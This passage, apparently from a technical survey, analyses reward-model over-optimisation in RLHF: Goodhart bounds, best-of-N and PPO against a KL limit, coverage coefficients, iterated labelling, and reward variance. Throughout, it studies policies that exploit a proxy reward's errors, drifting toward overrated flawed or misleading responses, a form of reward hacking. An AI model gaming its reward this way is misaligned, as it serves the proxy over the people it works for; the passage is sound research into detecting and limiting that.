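To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-3.3-Nemotron family as the gold oracle. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the base policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions. The base policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these to get 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

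They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using two optimisation methods. The first was best-of-N. The second, which they call tilting, reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their proxy scores to imitate the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. For both methods, they recorded the highest gold score at any strength of optimisation and fitted a formula with two free constants to the results.

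With the 0.6B proxy, accurate labels and best-of-N, a formula based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The √log M formula fit the data clearly better than the other two in every setting tested. It explained somewhat less of the variation, between 94.7% and 96.3%, in the noisy versions, where labels followed Bradley-Terry probabilities and 33.6% of them differed from the gold oracle's ranking.

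The experiment doesn't clearly separate √log M from log M, which explained 99.0% in the first case. The two fits didn't differ significantly in any of the four settings with the 0.6B proxy, where log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels, or for the 1.7B proxy with noisy labels and tilting. The difference was significant for both larger proxies when the labels were accurate. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line, deviating by at most about 4% of the total rise. Returns diminish steeply under both forms, but the choice between them would matter more for extrapolation. From 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, √log M predicts a further rise equal to 59% of the one already observed, and log M predicts 74%.

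The experiment's design limits what the fit can confirm. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve may therefore depend on the variety of prompts as much as on the number of comparisons, and a developer can't use it to predict what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve. The test responses were also all new. In the theoretical model, labels carry no information about unlabelled responses, so the model, taken literally, predicts no gain on the test responses. The gains must come from the reward models' ability to generalise from similar text, which the theory reduces to the single number p.

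The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed either. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions had a longer tail of low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. They take the good fit as a sign that the formula still works despite such departures from its assumptions. They also used the gold oracle to find each peak, so the curve shows the gain from stopping at the best moment. A developer doesn't have that oracle and will gain less by guessing when to stop.

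### What remains open for online training

Aouad and colleagues leave more general reward distributions, adaptive labelling, human labels and actual policy training for future work. Online training from human feedback involves the last three.

The theory assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards. Online, the policy generates the pairs, and earlier labels have already shaped the policy. Within the theory's model, this would help only to a limited extent. An unlabelled response's reward is independent of all earlier labels, so those labels can't be used to choose a better new response to try, and the upper bound still applies. Adaptive labelling would make it easier to approach that bound. With accurate labels, a sorting procedure that chooses each comparison based on earlier results can rank about 20,000 responses with 300,000 comparisons, while comparing every pair would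 cover only 775. At p = 0.001, about 20 of these 20,000 responses would suit a typical prompt.

Online labelling is promising mostly because real responses resemble one another. Once the labels favour a certain kind of answer, the policy can produce variations on it for the oracle to label too. The independence assumption excludes both this benefit and the danger that, when the oracle overrates a kind of answer, training will produce variations that the oracle overrates even more.

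Gao and colleagues give a rough prediction for one version of online labelling, in which developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model after every stage of reinforcement learning. Suppose k stages each cover a distance of d/k. If each new reward model has the same a and b as the first, and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Fresh labels thus add b·d·log k to the gain. For the earlier curve with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, splitting a run of 20 nats into two stages would raise the gain from 0.90 to 1.52. The whole improvement comes from the b term, so new labels would reduce the extremal form of Goodhart's law and leave the regressional form unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. It can't hold for arbitrarily many stages, since the formula grows without limit as k increases. It also assumes that the oracle labels the later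 policies' responses as reliably as the earlier ones.

Both of Aouad and colleagues' methods select from the same 8,192 base-policy responses per prompt, without training a policy. A trained policy can move toward responses that the base policy gives less than once in 8,192 attempts. The reward model was probably trained on few such responses, so its errors on them may be larger than any this test could detect.

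### An exact formula for the gain in proxy reward

The bound σ√(2K) limits what any policy can gain. For a policy that exactly solves the KL-regularised objective, Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the gain itself:

E_π[r̂] − E_base[r̂] = β · [KL(π ‖ π_base) + KL(π_base ‖ π)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*, which measures the distance between the two policies in both directions. The proof starts from the rearranged solution that DPO uses, r̂ = β·log(π/π_base) + β·log Z. The right-hand side has mean β·KL(π ‖ π_base) + β·log Z over the trained policy's responses and mean −β·KL(π_base ‖ π) + β·log Z over the base policy's responses. Subtracting the second mean from the first cancels the Z term. The proof requires no assumption about the distribution of rewards.

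The formula applies to the proxy reward, which is what training optimises. In the earlier example with ordinary, good and flawed responses, the two divergences at β = 1 are 0.33 and 0.18. Their sum, 0.51, matches the rise in mean proxy reward from 0.12 to 0.63, although mean true reward fell. The change in true reward follows from the earlier covariance identity.

The result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows that the square-root relationship between gain and KL divergence isn't universal. They say it disproves the relationship, but the two agree exactly when rewards are normally distributed. Suppose r̂ has standard deviation σ under the base policy. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r̂/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. Each of the two KL divergences is then σ²/(2β²), so β times their sum is σ²/β, which equals the shift in the mean. Setting K = σ²/(2β²) gives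 β = σ/√(2K), so the gain is σ√(2K), the first limit that Aouad and colleagues derive.

The square-root formula can be far off for other distributions. If the base policy answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and a correct answer earns one point, the largest possible gain is 0.5, which the policy reaches at 0.69 nats. The formula would give a gain of 0.59 at that point and keep rising.

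If the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal with positive correlation ρ, the same calculation gives a true gain of ρσ*√(2K), where σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward. An oracle with a correlation of 0.5 delivers half the gain of a perfect one at every divergence, and true reward never falls. In Gao and colleagues' notation, a is √2·ρσ* and b is zero. The decline they measured must therefore come from rewards that don't fit this pattern, for example because the relationship between proxy and true reward weakens or reverses among the highest-scoring responses.

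### Best-of-N, PPO and GRPO against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used only base-policy samples to estimate the best possible gain, and checked how much of it common methods achieve. In the safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In the summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. They ran PPO and GRPO with at least a dozen combinations of settings per task, and best-of-N with N up to 10,000. The table gives each method's largest gain within the range of divergence for which they estimated the best possible gain.

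| Method | Safety, up to 9.1 nats | Share of limit | Summarisation, up to 8.0 nats | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

The near-perfect match between best-of-N and the limit is partly built into the comparison. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit by reweighting 10,000 samples per prompt. The most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on the highest-scoring sample, at a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Best-of-10,000 also returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples, so the two must be close at that end of the range. The finding that best-of-N also stayed near the limit at smaller divergences is more informative. Theory supports this finding, at least for normally distributed rewards. Best-of-100 gains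 2.51σ on average, compared with a limit of 2.69σ at the same divergence, and best-of-10 achieves 92% of the limit at its divergence.

PPO and GRPO fell well short across the whole range. Monteiro Paes and colleagues see this as a structural weakness of current reinforcement learning methods, although a wider search over settings might have narrowed the gap. Their results match Gao and colleagues' observation that PPO uses divergence inefficiently. Best-of-N, however, has to generate N responses for every one it returns.

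These results don't show that best-of-N is the safer way to optimise an imperfect oracle, because the same reward model served as both the training target and the measure of success. A method that gains more proxy reward per nat of divergence can also exploit the proxy's errors at a smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues scored outputs with a separate gold oracle and found that PPO was less efficient than best-of-N but reached a higher gold score.

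## Why does it matter where the oracle is accurate?

Developers can only measure an oracle's accuracy on a particular set of responses, usually generated by the base policy or an older model. Training shifts the policy toward other responses, where the measured accuracy may not hold. In the example with ordinary, good and flawed responses, the oracle scores 99% of the base policy's responses exactly right, and its mean squared error across all of them is only 0.16. After training at β = 0.5, flawed responses are 72 times as common as under the base policy, so the same oracle's mean squared error on the trained policy's responses is 11.5.

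### The coverage coefficient

As in the covariance identity, let w(y) be a response's multiplier, π(y | x) / π_base(y | x). Then

E_π[error²] = E_base[w · error²] ≤ w_max · E_base[error²],

where w_max is the largest value of w for any response. The two sides are equal when all the error falls on the responses that training multiplies most. This is the case in the example, where 72 × 0.16 = 11.5.

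A single response can determine w_max, so theorists often use an average ratio instead. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

C = E_π[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] = E_base[w²].

A large coefficient means poor coverage. C is 1 when the two policies are identical. For a policy that always gives the same response, C is 1/p, where p is that response's probability under the base policy. Writing ε² for the mean squared error on base responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

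E_π[|error|] = E_base[w · |error|] ≤ √(E_base[w²] · E_base[error²]) = √(C · ε²).

The table applies this bound to the example, where ε² = 0.16.

| | Base policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio w_max | 1 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 72 |
| Coverage coefficient C | 1 | 1.13 | 3.09 | 52.1 |
| Mean absolute error on the policy's own responses | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 2.88 |
| Upper bound √(C · ε²) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 2.89 |

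The bound is loose for the base policy and almost exact at β = 0.5, where the policy mostly produces the responses that the oracle misjudges.

No average error is small enough to be safe for every base policy. If an oracle with mean squared error ε² is wrong about only one kind of response, which has base probability p, it can overrate that kind by ε/√p. With an ε² of 0.0001, it could overrate a one-in-a-million response by ten points. For any one base policy with finitely many responses, a small enough ε² rules out a large loss, but how small it must be depends on the policy's rarest responses.

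The bound can also be too pessimistic. Adding ten points to every response's score raises the mean squared error by about 100 without changing the trained policy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, and they use it partly because it is the most common.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't limit the coverage coefficient C. Suppose a policy matches the base policy except that 1% of the time it gives a response that the base policy gives one time in a billion. Its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2, but its C is about 100,000. Limiting KL divergence restricts how much of the policy's output can be poorly covered, but barely limits how poor the coverage of that part can be.

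### Coverage of the trained policy and of a good policy

To see which responses the oracle needs to score accurately, compare the trained policy π with some good policy that a developer would like to match. Since r* = r̂ − error, the true reward that the trained policy loses relative to the good one is

E_good[r*] − E_π[r*] = (E_good[r̂] − E_π[r̂]) + E_π[error] − E_good[error].

If training maximises the proxy reward, the first bracket is zero or negative. The loss is then at most the amount by which the oracle overrates the trained policy's responses, plus any amount by which it underrates the good policy's responses.

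The base policy may cover the good policy reasonably well, but coverage of the trained policy is harder to ensure because training shifts the policy toward overrated responses. Pessimistic methods lower a response's score when there is little evidence for it, so r̂ rarely exceeds r*. The term E_π[error] is then close to zero or negative, and the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the good policy.

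### When more comparisons don't help

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this difference can determine whether training succeeds. They assume that d known features describe each response, that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The dataset of n comparisons is fixed, and the policy always gives the response with the highest fitted score.

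Under these assumptions, maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a reward model, recovers the true weights at a rate of √(d/n). This rate applies only in directions where the compared responses differ. If the two responses in every pair have the same value for some feature, we cannot estimate that feature's weight from the labels.

Their Theorem 3.9 describes a case with four possible responses in which maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 points of true reward on average, for every n above 1. A pessimistic version's loss in the same case shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If all four responses kept appearing in linked comparisons as n grew, maximum likelihood would eventually find the right scores. The failure therefore requires some comparisons to remain extremely rare or absent.

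Suppose a response is one point worse than the best one and appears in only one comparison, against the best. It has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score, and the policy then always chooses it. The expected loss is 0.27 points, no matter how many comparisons include the other responses.

The pessimistic version subtracts a margin from each score, and the margin is larger when fewer comparisons bear on that score, so a single lucky win is not enough to put a response first. The method would also pass over a rarely compared response that really was the best, so its guarantee requires good coverage of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues measure this coverage with a coefficient Λ, which is again larger when coverage is poorer. Their Theorem 3.10 shows that in the worst case every method's loss is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). If Λ doubles, a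 method therefore needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

Coverage here applies to features rather than individual texts, so a response that nobody has compared still counts as covered if the labelled pairs vary in the features that matter for it. This is less strict than the ratio π/π_base and closer to how reward models generalise. But Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, while a typical reward model also adjusts its features during training. A developer who calculated coverage from the features of an unfinished reward model could miss a quality that the model hasn't learned to represent.

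Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis gives a reason for penalising movement away from the base policy, since the penalty keeps the policy near the data. This supports some restriction on movement, but it doesn't imply that a KL penalty works better than stopping training early, and Gao and colleagues found no such advantage in their experiments.

### Best-of-N goes wrong as N grows

Huang and colleagues studied methods that improve responses without training, with the base policy and reward model both fixed. An algorithm may draw responses to a prompt and observe their proxy rewards and base probabilities, but never their true rewards. For any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base policy allows, they prove that there is a case in which some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C beats the algorithm by at least

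¼√(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.25. Drawing more responses can't remove this loss, because the missing information is about the true reward. The theorem is about worst cases, so a particular reward model may do much better.

Another weakness of best-of-N is that its error bound grows with N. Each of the N draws is a given response y with probability π_base(y | x), so best-of-N returns y with probability at most N · π_base(y | x). Hence w_max is at most N, the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most N · ε², and the average overrating is at most √(N · ε²).

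That growth can occur. Suppose one base response in N is flawed, and the oracle overrates it by ε√N, enough to rank it first, but scores everything else correctly. The mean squared error is ε², as required. For large N, about 63% of sets of N draws contain a flawed response, so the selected responses are overrated by about 0.63 · ε√N on average. With ε = 0.1 and N = 100, for example, 1% of base responses are flawed and overrated by one point, and the average error among selected responses is about 0.63. The growth stops only when the error reaches the limits of the reward scale.

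*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) contrasts the loss in true reward with the win rate, the probability that the selected response scores at least as high as a single base response. The paper restates a lower bound from Huang and colleagues, under which the loss can grow roughly as √N, where N is the number of sampled responses. The win rate as judged by the proxy is N/(N + 1), or about 99% at N = 100. A developer who monitors only this win rate would therefore see steady improvement even if the loss in true reward were growing.

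Reducing N helps only to a point, because best-of-N needs enough samples to find a good response. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right N, best-of-N can match the best possible guarantee up to constants if w_max for the good policy is bounded. If only the average ratio C is bounded, best-of-N can fall short of the best possible guarantee even with the best N. Choosing N also requires knowing how accurate the reward model is and how well the base policy covers good responses, which developers usually don't know.

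In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline on problems with known answers. They drew responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and selected among them with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at N = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on the reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard.

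Yu and colleagues attribute these declines to reward models that are reasonably accurate on typical responses but unreliable on atypical ones. At N = 512, even mildly unusual responses can cause errors, because a type that occurs once in 200 responses will appear in 92% of sets of 512 draws. Lowering the scores of atypical responses removed most of the decline on GSM8K, which supports their explanation.

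### How the guarantee depends on β

In KL-regularised training, β has the role that N has in best-of-N. Proposition 4 of Monteiro Paes and colleagues compares training on the proxy with training on the true reward at the same β. The difference in true reward is at most

(W/β) · SD_base(r*) · ε,

where SD_base(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward across base responses. W is an upper limit on w, both for the two trained policies and for those that training on any weighted average of the two rewards would give. If both rewards always lie between −B and B, then W is at most e^(2B/β). It is also at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the base policy's rarest response.

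At a fixed β, the loss therefore goes to zero as ε does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this as a reason to train reward models for small squared error. But the constant grows exponentially as β falls, until 1/p becomes the smaller limit. For long texts, p is so small that this second limit rarely helps. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the first limit on W is e^20, or about 485 million.

The formula gives only a weak guarantee, even in the example. Shifting both rewards down by one point, which doesn't affect training, puts them between −2 and 2. The standard deviation of r* is 0.31, and ε is 0.4. At β = 2, the proposition guarantees a loss of at most 0.45, while the actual loss is 0.04. If each type is treated as a single response, the guaranteed maximum rises to 6.7 at β = 1 and 24 at β = 0.5. These last two bounds rule nothing out, because true rewards in the example span only two points.

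Jain and colleagues obtain a much milder dependence on β by assuming that errors are normally distributed with mean zero across base responses. They analyse a version of best-of-N that adds random noise to the scores, which for large N gives the same policy as the KL-regularised objective. Up to constant factors, its loss relative to a policy with coverage coefficient C is at most

β · C + ε²/β + √C · ε.

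The first term reflects that the penalty holds the policy back from the good one. The second is the cost of over-optimisation, and the third is the unavoidable loss from Huang and colleagues' theorem. The second term comes from applying the inequality behind the σ√(2K) bound to f = error/β, which gives

E_π[error] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base) ≤ β · log E_base[exp(error/β)],

and for normal errors the right-hand side is ε²/(2β). Setting β = ε/√C makes the first two terms of the bound equal, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the loss is then at most 3√C · ε. This is 12 times Huang and colleagues' lower limit.

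The formula depends heavily on the assumption of normal errors, which excludes the rare, large overratings that training amplifies most. Suppose the good policy in the example always gives good responses, so that C = 1/0.09, or 11.1. The formula then gives β = 0.12. At that value almost every response is flawed, and the policy loses two points relative to the good one, the largest loss possible. At β = 0.5, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.7, but it would be at most 0.2 if the errors were normally distributed with the same mean and variance.

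### Do fresh labels restore coverage?

All these results assume fixed data, but a developer can collect new labels on the trained policy's responses and retrain the reward model. In the example, 1,000 pairs from the base policy include about 20 that compare a flawed response with another type. The policy trained at β = 0.5 produces about 400 such pairs per 1,000, so correct labels would expose the error much sooner.

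Researchers who train policies inside learned simulators face a similar problem. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one step that a policy learns to repeat. They bound the gap between simulated and real performance by a measure of local error times a coverage constant, and choose new data to reduce that constant. On continuous control tasks, choosing data this way reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most to the policy. They argue that the same approach applies to reward models.

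Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated labelling on language models. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold oracle was a reward model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold oracle labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL weight of 0.0001. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

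They varied three choices:

- The new proxy could learn from the latest labels only, from all labels so far, or from a sample of all labels that kept the dataset the same size.
- Training could use the latest proxy alone, combine the scores of all proxies so far, or average their parameters.
- The policy could continue from the previous round, restart from the base policy, or start from a mixture of earlier parameters.

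Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round and gold scores rose, but most methods gained little after the third round. Pooling all the labels worked much better than the other ways of handling the data. Sampling equally from all rounds and continuing from the latest policy was the worst combination. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration.

Coverage is one explanation for the advantage of pooling. If a dataset combines k rounds in equal shares, the ratio of any policy to the pooled data is at most k times its ratio to the data from any single round. Pooling four rounds therefore worsens coverage of the latest responses by at most a factor of four, and keeps the earlier ones covered. Using only the latest data can leave large gaps. At β = 0.1, the policy in the example almost always gives flawed responses, so new pairs would compare flawed responses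 only with each other and provide no information about how they rank against the rest.

Pooling also provides more labels. By the fourth round there are about 4,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 from the latest round alone. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The two studies used different models and data, but some of the benefit in Wolf and colleagues' results may come from the number of labels rather than where they were collected. Comparing four pooled rounds with a single round of 4,000 comparisons from the base policy would separate the two effects.

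Restarting from the base policy was robust but limited how far training could go, while policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The example suggests why recovery can fail. At β = 0.5, the first-round policy still gives good responses 12% of the time, so a corrected reward model can reinforce them. At β = 0.1, it gives a good response about twice in 100 million attempts. Under the exact solution of the objective, a second round with correct labels and the same β would still make good responses dominant, but actual training would almost certainly never generate one to reinforce.

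Fresh labels are also a round out of date, because they describe the previous policy's responses and training against the new proxy changes the policy again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers instead compare the pairs whose difference in features is least covered by earlier comparisons. This could reveal an error before the policy has drifted toward it, but only if the features capture the relevant difference.

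### A better source or the same oracle again

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the same gold oracle supplied the new labels and evaluated the results, so every new label was correct by the standard used for evaluation. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the new labels come from a better source than the proxy. It doesn't test whether more labels from a flawed oracle improve the policy.

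Let r_oracle be the scores implied by the labels, and let r̂ be the reward model fitted to them. Then

E_π[|r̂ − r*|] ≤ E_π[|r̂ − r_oracle|] + E_π[|r_oracle − r*|].

The coverage bound applies to the first term on the right. Labels on the policy's own responses bring the fitted model closer to the oracle on those responses and average out random labelling mistakes. The second term contains the oracle's systematic errors. It doesn't depend on how well the labelled responses cover the policy, and it grows if the policy drifts toward responses the oracle misjudges.

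In the example, using 400 informative pairs instead of 20 would only let the reward model estimate the flawed oracle's preference more precisely, and retraining at the same β would again make most responses flawed. If a better source labelled the same pairs correctly, retraining from the base policy would bring the true reward close to what perfect labels give.

Labelling new pairs with the fitted reward model adds no information. If the labels follow the model's own Bradley-Terry probabilities, its current scores already minimize the expected training loss, so retraining on those labels does not correct the model's errors.

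A source can be better because it has an answer key, more time or the ability to run a program. A larger model helps only if it is right about the responses that the first oracle overrates. The gold oracle in Liu and colleagues' experiment was much larger than the judges used in training, but it also overrated the policy's misleading text. Checking a new source on base responses would not reveal such errors, for the same reason that it doesn't reveal the first oracle's.

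An imperfect reward model can still help a better source by finding responses worth labelling. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) approaches the use of such models through policy coverage. One link between performance and coverage follows directly from the KL-regularised objective. Let π_best be the policy that maximises it for the true reward. Substituting r* = β log(π_best/π_base) + β log Z into the objective gives

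E_π[r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_best).

A policy therefore falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π_best. If training on an imperfect reward model produces a policy close to the maximum, that policy must be close to π_best, so labels on its responses will cover much of the responses that matter.

A policy can be useful in this way even when its average quality has fallen. At β = 1, training on the flawed oracle in the example lowers the mean true reward but makes good responses twice as common. The share of pairs that compare a good response with a flawed one rises 30-fold, from 0.18% to 5.4%. With a better source, 1,000 pairs from this policy would be far more informative than 1,000 base pairs. At β = 0.1 this advantage disappears, because only about one response in 54 million is good.

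## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Poor coverage is one reason a reward model with a good accuracy score can still train a bad policy. Accuracy also does not measure some properties that affect training, even when the test responses come from the right policy.

Developers usually compare reward models by pairwise accuracy on a fixed test set. RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and measures how often a reward model scores the preferred one higher. This takes far less compute than training a policy with each candidate reward model.

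Accuracy counts all misranked pairs equally, whether or not training would amplify the mistake. It also ignores the size of score differences, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 3 points.

### What accuracy predicts when errors are random

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what accuracy would reveal in a simple case. The proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. They solved the problem numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives a formula:

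accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a ρ of 0.31, 75% to 0.71, and 90% to 0.95. Since the true gain is proportional to ρ when rewards are normal, a more accurate reward model always trains a better policy in this case.

To test real reward models, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, swapping a different share of the training labels for each. Each served as the gold oracle with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings. They optimised a policy with best-of-N and with PPO without a KL penalty. They divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold oracle directly.

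Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak, which understates correlations of that size. They also found that policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy often differed widely in quality, which matters more to a developer choosing between two good reward models.

The experiment's design probably favours accuracy. The ten reward models share an architecture and differ mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, and random label errors are close to what the formula assumes. The reward models that developers choose between also differ in size, training data and biases.

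Wen, Lou and colleagues also looked for test sets on which a reward model's accuracy better predicts policy performance. Using responses from the policy's own starting model didn't clearly help, as the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-N. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. Accuracy was most predictive for PPO when measured on pairs of a high-ranking and a middling response, and for best-of-N when measured on pairs of a middling and a poor one. The researchers suggest that PPO optimises harder, so it depends more on how well the reward model ranks the best responses.

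### Do moderately accurate reward models work best?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of Google language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for between 2 and 5,730 steps. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They report that moderate accuracy produced the best policies on all three tasks and for all three sizes of T5.

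The evidence is too limited to support a general rule. The models that evaluated the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models used in training. The paper lists a single random seed and highlights the best result from many runs. Most of those runs used a reward model of intermediate accuracy, so the best result would often come from one of them by chance alone. Accuracy also varied with how long the reward model was trained, so the experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and overfitting.

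However, shared errors don't explain the result. If the evaluators made the same errors as the most accurate reward models, they would have favoured the policies trained with those models. The result still supports the weaker conclusion that the most accurate reward model need not train the best policy. Chen and colleagues also noticed that on relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one.

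### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why variability matters. For a given prompt, they define the *reward variance* of a reward model under a policy as

Var_π[r̂] = E_π[(r̂(x, y) − E_π[r̂])²].

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. It is small when the policy's usual responses get similar scores.

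The link to training is easiest to see for a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for every response. The probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Raising the logit of response y slightly changes the mean proxy reward at the rate

π(y) · (r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]).

Together these rates form the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. Its squared length is the sum of π(y)² · (r̂(y) − E_π[r̂])² over all responses. Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), that sum is at most the reward variance. When the variance is low, the gradient is therefore close to zero, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

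Razin and colleagues prove that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, so a gradient that starts small doesn't grow quickly. Their Theorem 1 applies to policies that, like real language models, generate text one token at a time. The time needed to raise any reward, including the true reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

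### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose responses to a prompt are gibberish, poor, ordinary or good, and two reward models rank them correctly. The "even" model reproduces the true rewards. The "bunched" model covers the same range, but almost all of that range separates gibberish from everything else.

| | Gibberish | Poor | Ordinary | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
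| Even model's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bunched model's score | 0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Capable policy | 0.1% | 40% | 49.9% | 10% |
| Weak policy | 50% | 40% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

Under the simplified policy, the true reward initially rises at a rate equal to the sum, over the four responses, of π(y)² · (r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]) · (r*(y) − E_π[r*]).

| | Capable policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, even model | 0.41 | 0.44 |
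| Reward variance, bunched model | 0.012 | 1.99 |
| Initial rise in true reward, even model | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Initial rise in true reward, bunched model | 0.012 | 0.321 |

The bunched model improves the capable policy only a tenth as fast as the even model does. But it improves the weak policy 2.4 times as fast, although the even model's scores are the true rewards. This is because half of the weak policy's responses are gibberish, which the bunched model penalises heavily. Its advantage would disappear once training had removed most of the gibberish.

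Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both effects for the simplified policy with exact gradients. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks almost every pair is fast because it scores a single good response far above all others. They also construct two reward models and two families of starting policies where each reward model trains one family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't capture this dependence on the starting policy.

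A small spread in rewards also affects the final policy. At β = 0.5, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective multiplies the odds of a good response over an ordinary one by 7.4 with the even model, but only by 1.2 with the bunched one. Best-of-N selects the same responses with either model.

Multiplying all scores by a constant would increase their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this didn't change their results. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses. When the gradient is small, random variation can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores amplifies that variation along with the gradient.

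### Tests of reward variance

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the others. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold oracle, and trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth proxy kept the gold oracle's ranking but shrank the differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

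| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold oracle | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold oracle | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

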